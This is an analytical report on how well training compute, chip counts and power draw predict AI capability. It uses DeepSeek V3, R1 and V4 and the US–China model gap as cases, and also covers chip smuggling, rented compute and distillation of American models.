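DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

The sum excludes earlier research and trial runs. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 10–23% of research spending. If DeepSeek was similar, its research for V3, including the final run, cost $25–58 million. The 5,000 post-training hours also exclude the training of an internal R1-series model that wrote the reasoning examples V3 learned from.

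Training FLOP follows from the model's size. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the cost at about 250 billion operations per training token, which gives a second estimate:

> From active parameters: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
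>
> From operations per token: 250 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The higher figure probably includes attention, which the first formula omits. The chip-hours are consistent with both figures. An H800 has the same peak rate as an H100, so 2.664 million hours could yield at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and the two figures imply that V3 achieved 35–39% of that. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard scaling formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours. The hours are plausible for a model of this size, though some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers. The token count is the only input that outsiders can't check, because it can't be determined from the published parameters.

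V3's scores were close to those of much more expensive models. DeepSeek itself ran all the tests below, but the GPQA score it measured for Llama 3.1-405B matches Epoch AI's.

| Model | Training FLOP | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | MATH-500 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 75.9% | 59.1% | 42.0% | 90.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.3% | 51.1% | 24.5% | 73.8% | 17.1% |
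| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not published | 72.6% | 49.9% | 38.8% | 74.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | not published | 78.0% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 78.3% | 28.4% |

SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to repair real software, and SimpleQA tests recall of facts. Only one of the three rivals, Llama 3.1-405B, has a known training FLOP count, and V3 beat it on all five tests with less than a tenth of the compute. V3 was weakest on recall, where it trailed both closed models.

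Tuning to the benchmarks can't explain the whole result. DeepSeek also measured how well the base models, before any post-training, predicted a standard collection of text. V3's loss was 0.548 bits per byte and Llama's was 0.542, so the two were almost equally good at the task that pretraining directly optimizes. On MMLU-Pro, however, V3's base model scored 64.4% and Llama's scored 52.8%, a difference that a monitor could not have predicted from the two models' losses.

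### Which design choices saved compute

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. Zhao and colleagues compare V3's 250 billion operations per token with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1-405B. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that training the dense 70-billion-parameter model Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens, close to V3's total, took around 6 million hours on H200s. That is more than twice the hours V3 took on chips with the same peak rate.

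DeepSeek also got more useful work from each chip-hour by running most of the arithmetic in FP8. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

The H800's slow links were a harder problem. Data moves at 160 GB/s between chips in the same eight-chip server but at only 50 GB/s between servers. Without changes, sending tokens to their experts would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and wrote a scheduler, DualPipe, that feeds batches through the model from both ends, so chips compute on one batch while exchanging data for another.

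DeepSeek made other changes to get more capability per FLOP, with uneven results. For example, it trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on a programming test from 44.5% to 53.7% but lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 67.5% to 66.6%.

Mixture of experts lowers training FLOP, and therefore chip-hours and energy. FP8 and DualPipe lower chip-hours and energy but leave the FLOP total unchanged. Better training objectives and data change none of the three, so these measures can't detect them.

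### How many chips DeepSeek owned

The 2,048 H800s were the cluster for one run, and DeepSeek has never published how many chips it has in total. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, made up of roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The H20 is a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China after the US banned H800 exports there. SemiAnalysis valued DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion. That same month Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said without offering evidence that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of export controls.

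Both claims give the same chip count, but an H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak rate, so SemiAnalysis' fleet equals about 24,500 H100s by that measure, half of Wang's figure. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether they fell under export bans, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that the company had more than the V3 cluster, since it mentions experiments on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

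A large fleet is consistent with the $5.576 million figure for V3's official training, which took about 318 chip-years, or 1.3% of what the fleet described by SemiAnalysis could do in a year. Some commentators mistook the cost of this one run for the company's whole budget, and others took the size of the fleet as proof that the cost was false. Both groups ignored how much of the fleet's time went to the run.

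### What an observer would have predicted for V3

The table below shows how an observer in late 2024 could have used each measure to predict V3's score on GPQA Diamond. Each prediction starts from Llama 3.1-405B's 51% and applies Epoch's trend of 12 points for every tenfold increase in training FLOP. V3 actually scored 59%.

| What the observer knows | V3 relative to Llama 3.1-405B | Predicted score | Error |
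|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 0.09 times | 38% | 21 points too low |
| Chips in the training cluster | 0.13 times (2,048 against 16,384) | 40% | 19 points too low |
| Power of the training cluster | 0.13 times (about 3 MW against 25 MW) | 40% | 19 points too low |
| Total fleet, as SemiAnalysis estimated it | 0.6 times (estimated run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) | 48% | 11 points too low |

Power gives the same answer as the chip count because I assume H800 and H100 servers draw equal power. The fleet row uses middle values for utilization, allocation and idle time from the B200 example. It overestimates V3's training FLOP sevenfold, yet comes closest to V3's capability because the two errors happen to partly cancel. A monitor could easily mistake this for evidence that the method works.

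An error of 21 points corresponds to a factor of more than 50 in training FLOP at Epoch's slope, though the slope comes from a noisy trend across many developers. Starting from DeepSeek's own earlier model would also have produced a large error. V2 scored 35% in the same tests with about 10^24 FLOP, so the rule would have predicted 42% for V3, 17 points too low.

### R1 and the price of reasoning

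R1 is V3 with reasoning training added. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, then R1 for about 80 hours on the same chips. Preparing example data took another 5,000 chip-hours. Together these steps took about 147,000 chip-hours, which is 5% of V3's total and would cost $295,000 at $2 an hour. As with V3, this figure leaves out experiments, including those on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.

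The share of training FLOP was probably even smaller. At the 5–20% of peak that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning, the two runs would have used between 2.5 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1–3% of V3's pretraining. The estimate that R1-Zero used a fifth as much FLOP as V3's pretraining, made before DeepSeek disclosed these hours, now looks much too high. Reaching it would have required the 512 chips to run at roughly 90% of their 8-bit peak.

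R1 improved greatly on V3 with little additional training. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, up from V3's 39.2%, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, up from 59.1%. OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2% and 75.7% in the same comparison. GPT-4.5, trained with an estimated 2 × 10^26 FLOP, came out a month after R1, and OpenAI reported scores of 36.7% on the AIME and 71.4% on GPQA. R1 therefore matched GPT-4.5 on science questions and more than doubled its score on competition mathematics with about a sixtieth of the training FLOP, though R1 also reasoned at length before each answer.

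A prediction from R1's total training FLOP would have put its GPQA score a fraction of a point above V3's, which was 12 points too low. Someone watching the hardware would have seen 512 chips drawing about 0.8 MW for less than two weeks. If they had mistaken this for a complete training run and assumed V3's utilization, they would have estimated about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a level at which most models barely beat guessing on GPQA. Nothing visible from outside would have suggested that DeepSeek was adding reasoning to a model it already had.

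DeepSeek kept building on V3 for over a year. According to The Decoder, R1, R1's May 2025 update, V3.1 and V3.2 all used the original V3 design, and V4 was the company's first new architecture since V3.

### V4: three times the compute, eight months behind

DeepSeek released preview versions of V4 on April 24, 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller Flash model has 13 billion active parameters and saw 32 trillion tokens. The same formula as before gives:

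> V4-Pro: 6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP
>
> V4-Flash: 6 × 13 × 10^9 × 32 × 10^12 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This count puts V4-Pro 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If attention adds as much as it seems to for V3, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Post-training would add more, since DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, programming and other fields, then trained one model to imitate them all.

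V4-Pro came 16 months after V3, and its pretraining used three times V3's training FLOP. Training FLOP for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, which would be a factor of 8.5 over 16 months.

V4-Flash used about a quarter less pretraining FLOP than V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. Flash also used a quarter of Pro's training FLOP and matched it on reasoning tasks when given more time to reason, though it did worse on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

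DeepSeek concluded that V4-Pro trailed the best models by about 3 to 6 months, because it fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, which covers Chinese technology, judged the gap to be larger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government body that tests AI models, ran V4-Pro on nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance, two of them not public. It found the model about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

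| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language (not public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
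| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Every 200 points in the overall score triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4-Pro's. The gap is small on the widely used public tests and large on the non-public ones. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result, which makes a faulty test setup unlikely. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to the public tests, or reported only the ones on which it did well. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing results, so I give its eight-month estimate more weight than DeepSeek's. An earlier CAISI evaluation also found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones.

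### Which chips trained V4

V3's abstract gives the chip-hours, but V4's does not. The Standard (2026) reported at V4's launch that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used, and other accounts conflict. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Huawei said its chips had done some of V4's training, and Fortune (2026) attributed a similar statement to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) wrote that no outsider knew the split between the two.

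Huawei has a commercial interest in the claim that its Ascend chips were used for some of V4's training, and "some" could mean a small stage after pretraining. V4's design does show an effort to suit Chinese hardware. DeepSeek wrote core routines in a language that can target different makers' chips, and it ran one routine, which reduces waiting between experts, on Ascends. But running software on Ascends isn't evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them.

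The move to Ascend seems to have delayed DeepSeek. The Chinese news site 36Kr, in ChinaTalk's translation, attributed V4's late arrival to moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend and to changes in the company's decision-making. It also reported a serious training failure in mid-2025. In August 2025, news reports described DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascends. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. It isn't clear whether this is the same failure that 36Kr reported.

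In June 2026 a group that included Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions said it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs and had updated every parameter. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, traced the claim to a social media post by the Shenzhen government. DeepSeek was not a named partner, so the work doesn't show how DeepSeek originally trained V4. Tom's Hardware objected that the announcement gave no benchmarks, running time or efficiency measure. A month later *SLAI T-Rex*, probably from the same project, described the engineering, which answers part of the objection.

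Post-training also takes much less compute than pretraining. At the 15% utilization calculated for Huawei's Pangu run, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs would need more than two and a half years to perform V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

The uncertainty about the chips carries over to any estimate of power. A 90-day pretraining run for V4-Pro would have needed either of these clusters:

| Hardware | Assumed utilization, 16-bit | Chips | Facility power |
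|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 35%, as for V3 | 3,600 | 5.5 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 15%, as for Pangu | 10,700 | 19 MW |

Someone who knew only the chip count or the power draw, and guessed the wrong chipmaker, would have misjudged V4's training FLOP by a factor of about three, which corresponds to about 4 to 5 ECI points. They would also have had to guess how long the run lasted.

Training FLOP would have predicted a lag of about 15 months, almost twice the eight months CAISI measured. The outside guess for Claude Mythos is about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times V4-Pro's total. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase, V4-Pro should have been 18 points behind, and the record rises 14 points a year. SemiAnalysis' old fleet estimate implies a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which gives a lag of 13 months. If Mythos used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the predicted lag would fall to about a year.

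### V5 on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily. The newspaper cited several industry sources and noted that Ascends had so far mainly run finished DeepSeek models (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) names the 950 as the main training chip.

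The number of chips need not be an obstacle. V3's training run achieved about 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak. If DeepSeek reached the same share on the Ascend 950, a run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the compute used to train V4-Pro, would take about 76,000 chips for 90 days. That is 7% of the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. However, DeepSeek will also need these chips to serve users, and the R2 failure suggests that keeping a large Ascend run stable is harder than finding the hardware.

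### Does the case refute compute as a predictor?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that methods can replace compute. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million on better chips and performed no better. The paper concludes that capability could keep rising even if growth in compute stopped, and that export controls cannot completely prevent China from building models near the frontier. R1 and V4 also support the argument. R1 matched GPT-4.5 on GPQA with a sixtieth of the training FLOP, and V4-Pro was eight months behind the frontier with roughly a hundredth of the FLOP used in the largest training run.

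Much of this depends on using Llama 3.1-405B for comparison. Meta chose a dense design, which took a lot of compute to reach that level. American developers have also trained models with little compute. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025, fewer GPU-hours than V3 took. If DeepSeek distilled American models, as American developers claim, some of the compute behind its results was used to train those models.

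The opposing view is that falling costs would have brought any competent developer to the same point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this in January 2025. He estimated that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year and judged V3 somewhat weaker than American models from about a year earlier. By his estimate, a training cost about an eighth of theirs would have been normal, and V3's was no lower. Amodei favors export controls and competes with DeepSeek, so he has an interest in this conclusion. CAISI's cost comparison gives it some independent support. V4-Pro scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and cost between 53% less and 41% more to run, depending on the benchmark.

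*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* also concludes that V3 follows the scaling laws. But its formulas predict what a model of V3's size costs to train, not how capable it is. They show that DeepSeek's reported figures are plausible, and don't explain why V3 scored so well.

DeepSeek's statements suggest that it was short of compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." 36Kr reported that limited computing power and cash led DeepSeek to postpone training V4 in image and video generation, and that it sought outside investors partly to train larger models. DeepSeek would have had less reason to want more chips if its strong methods could fully replace compute.

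The claim that DeepSeek was on trend is hard to test because estimates of the yearly fall in required training FLOP run from 1× to 50×, and almost any result fits that range. V3 doesn't fit the central estimate of 6× a year when Llama 3.1-405B is the starting point. At that rate, the required FLOP would have fallen by about half in the five months between the two models, but V3 used less than a tenth as much as Llama. The comparison with GPT-5 is less clear because OpenAI hasn't published its training FLOP. If GPT-5 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, V4-Pro reached the same level eight months later with a fifth as much, a 5× reduction that is close to the 3.3× the central estimate implies.

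I think both sides are partly right. Training FLOP failed badly at ranking developers at a given time when tested on V3 and R1, and chip count and power draw did no better. For V4, training FLOP correctly predicted that DeepSeek, with far less compute, would be behind, but the predicted lag was almost twice as long as the one CAISI measured. None of these models shows what DeepSeek would have built with ten times the chips, so they don't settle how much limited compute held it back.

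## National chip totals and the American–Chinese capability gap

A single company such as DeepSeek can do unusually well with few chips. National compute might predict capability more reliably, because a country's best model is the best that any of its developers can make. The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, and Epoch AI reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023. The country with more compute is therefore ahead, but this is only one comparison, and the United States also started earlier and spent more. Predicting the size of the lead from compute is a harder test.

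### How much compute each country has

The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China just over 14%, a ratio of about 5 to 1, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026). Epoch counted 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026, so those shares would be about 11 million for the United States and 2.1 million for China. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that also gave the United States about 74%, though it may rest on the same data.

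China's chip total is hard to estimate because many of its chips arrive through illegal or indirect channels. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 how much compute Chinese companies would have by the end of the year, according to Live Trading News.

| Channel | H100-equivalents, end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 1.7 million |
| Legal imports | 0.85 million |
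| Smuggled chips | about 1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | about 1 million |
| Total | 4.6 million |

Inspectors who counted only the chips inside China would miss those rented abroad, which make up more than a fifth of China's total. The Institute expects that total to be 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad.

Smuggling is the least certain part of China's chip total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the other channels are held fixed, that interval implies a total Chinese stock of about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents.

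The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to check the total in two ways. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud access and got about 2.7 million. A day later, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their workloads and got 2.8 million. The second analyst already knew the first result and admits to a good deal of guessing, so the agreement is weak evidence.

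The Institute for Progress also estimates that the American advantage is 50 to 100× in chip production but only about 10× in the compute each side can use. The difference comes from American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, and from chips that foreign factories make for suspected Chinese intermediaries. Even the 10× estimate is about twice the ratio in Epoch's shares, and the Institute supports it only by citing forthcoming work.

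Estimates of the largest training runs are no more certain. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its largest estimate for a leading Chinese model of 2025 is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The first figure is about 33 times the second, but Epoch labels both speculative.

China as a whole has enough chips for a much larger training run. At 30% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 220,000 H100s for 90 days, or about a tenth of China's 2.1 million H100-equivalents. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment, since a firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but not many. The obstacle is that no single Chinese developer controls most of the country's chips, whereas America's largest technology companies each have more than all their Chinese competitors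 combined, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long a Chinese model took to match a score that an American model had already reached. Epoch AI finds that the gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

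Several newer comparisons cover narrower groups of models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites Epoch AI's estimated gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Claude Opus 5.5.

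| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese against American models | since 2023 | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI, open-weight against closed models | since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, Chinese open-weight models | most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, Chinese open-weight models | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro | spring 2026 | about 8 months |
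| Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure understates how far the open-weight models trail the frontier. Epoch AI puts the same gap at 8 ECI points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year. Both figures can be right if the top score rises in jumps, because a model that has just matched a four-month-old record may still be far below one set last week.

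Reports of near parity rest on weaker measures. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as saying the gap had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. That percentage compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Like the ECI, Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero, so the percentage means little. The 39-point difference implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Voters also reward pleasant answers to ordinary questions, which a weaker model can answer nearly as well as a stronger one.

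In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 cut the American–Chinese capability gap to a few weeks, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. But Live Trading News reports that a joint American and British assessment found K3 well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities, and an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations put China's overall lag at six to eight months.

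Since then the gap seems to have widened. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index in ways that lowered Chinese scores. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese models to lag by up to nine months.

All these figures are based on models' public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

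### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

The Institute for Progress has also estimated how large the American lead should be. ChinaTalk reports its estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Given how capability has scaled with compute in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about 6.5 months, and the Institute attributes the difference to distillation.

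80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* and Live Trading News repeat the result but describe the ratio differently. For 80,000 Hours it compares the two countries' total computing power, and for Live Trading News it is an advantage in training compute. The accounts don't include a formula, but a simple model reproduces their numbers. Suppose that capability depends on effective compute, meaning training FLOP multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and both grow G-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold:

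> lead in years = ln R ÷ ln G

G must be about 13 for a ratio of 16 to give a 13-month lead. Each doubling of the ratio then adds a little over three months. Halving the lead is equivalent to cutting the ratio from 16 to 4, which is why 80,000 Hours likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

A value of 13 is reasonable for G, the yearly growth in training FLOP multiplied by the yearly growth in efficiency. Frontier training FLOP has grown about fivefold a year, so efficiency growth of 3× a year makes G 15 and the American lead 12 months. With the central estimate of 6× from Ho and colleagues, G is 30 and the lead is 10 months.

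Followers gain efficiency faster, however. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper that gave the catch-up rates discussed earlier, settles on about 20× a year. If a follower's training FLOP also grows fivefold, G is 100 and the lead is seven months, which equals Epoch's average. If its FLOP grows as slowly as DeepSeek's did between V3 and V4, the lead is about nine months.

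This version leaves little for distillation to explain, because the catch-up rate already reflects it. The match with Epoch's average is also partly circular, because the catch-up rate probably comes in part from the same Chinese models.

The choice of ratio makes an even larger difference. The table keeps the Institute's conversion and changes only the ratio.

| Compute ratio between the United States and China | Size | Implied lead |
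|---|---|---|
| Share of world computing power (Epoch AI) | 5× | 8 months |
| Compute each country can use (Institute for Progress) | 10× | 11 months |
| Leading laboratories (Institute for Progress, as reported) | 16× | 13 months |
| Largest training runs of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 33× | 16 months |
| Chip production (Institute for Progress) | 50–100× | 18–22 months |

The national shares predict roughly the gap that Epoch and CAISI measured, without assuming any effect from distillation. The production figures predict a gap nearly three times as large. The laboratories' ratio is probably the most relevant to who has the best model, because one company trains each model. But an outside observer counting chips would get a figure closer to the national shares, and would predict the gap correctly partly by accident.

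The Institute's own report on automated AI research gives different numbers from those in circulation. It pairs a 10× advantage with a lead of about eight months, and says that countering distillation could add about seven more, citing an unnamed US industry estimate. A lead of about 15 months from a 10× advantage is inconsistent with a lead of 13 months from a 16× advantage.

The estimate for distillation is the weakest step. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, which trained small models on the output of the company's own large model. Hindustan Times reports that one small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples. DeepSeek had two advantages that a Chinese laboratory lacks when it copies Claude to improve an already strong model. It could use R1's full reasoning, and its small models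 had much room to improve.

### How distillation works

Distilling a competitor's model (the teacher) into a developer's own (the student) works roughly as follows. The developer sends the teacher a large number of tasks, such as programming problems, often through false accounts or resellers. It records the teacher's answers, any visible reasoning, and the actions taken with tools such as a code editor. For programming tasks, it can run the code and discard answers that fail the tests. It then trains the student to predict the recorded text token by token, much as in pretraining, and may add reinforcement learning of its own.

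Distillation takes little compute because the student model trains only on worked solutions. The teacher's developer has already run the many attempts, including failures, that reinforcement learning requires. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their compute on techniques like reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

The student needs little compute, as a rough calculation shows. If 180 million recorded messages contained 2,000 tokens each, they would total 3.6 × 10^11 tokens. Training a model of V4-Pro's size on them once would take about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. Someone monitoring chips or power could not notice such a small increase.

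Chips still matter in distillation because a student model much smaller than its teacher can learn less from it, as the Institute for Progress points out. A country with few chips has trouble training and running a student large enough to benefit fully.

### Evidence of distillation, and the Chinese replies

*China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* (Wildeford and Bearman) describes evidence of distillation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in early 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic's count had grown to more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. Alibaba accounted for over 151 million of them and, according to ChinaTalk, concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees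 had written code to collect its models' outputs and had used intermediaries to get around its restrictions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that a single campaign may benefit several companies, because other Chinese developers can distill from the first one to succeed.

Chinese models also measurably resemble American ones, and some identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. The self-identification is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the web is full of chatbot text that any developer might collect by accident.

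Most of the evidence of distillation comes from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic argues that stopping distillation and closing the gaps in export controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, so it has an interest in the result. But its countermeasures may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests that it believes its own account. A large number of messages doesn't show how much capability the student models gained. Outsiders also can't check how Anthropic separated distillers from the many customers who use Claude for ordinary work.

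China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot, including that it used restricted chips, entirely unfounded. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. In late July, Beijing denounced American "hegemony" in AI, accused American companies of copying Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

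The countercharge has some basis. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, notes that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its Inkling model. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could do this legally, whereas Anthropic forbids using its models' text this way.

AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One account gives fear of the White House as the reason. Another paraphrases Zhang as saying that copying Claude can keep closing the gap but will hardly ever lead to overtaking Claude.

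New restrictions on distillation will test its value better than the arguments so far. Anthropic says its latest defenses have, on early evidence, cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If distillation is worth six months or more, the gap should grow towards a year over the next generation of Chinese models. But the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips, so either cause could explain a wider gap. Distillers may also adapt. ChinaTalk notes that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that the teacher model's actions in a programming task remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

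### Other reasons for a small gap

Chinese developers can learn from American ones without copying their models' outputs. Epoch AI describes knowledge spreading through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and teams that reconstruct methods from public information. Knowing that something is possible also helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed o1.

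ChinaTalk calls the combined advantage "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Part of the advantage is lower prices. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and training environments, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following the United States is worth more than 6.5 months to China.

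Talent explains less of the gap than one might expect. According to Hindustan Times, more than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in the United States. ChinaTalk cites Epoch's Anson Ho, who sees no particular reason for labs with little compute to find better methods faster than labs with plenty, which can run more experiments. Chinese inventions that save compute also help American companies once published.

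Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, which narrows the gap by giving them more compute than a count of chips in China would show. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives full of training data, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s rented in Thailand. If that is true, one of China's best models depended little on chips in China, and inspectors in China would not have seen the cluster or its power draw.

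Public benchmarks may also overstate the capability of models behind the frontier. If other Chinese models share V4-Pro's weakness on non-public tests, the American lead is larger than public scores show and closer to what chip totals would predict.

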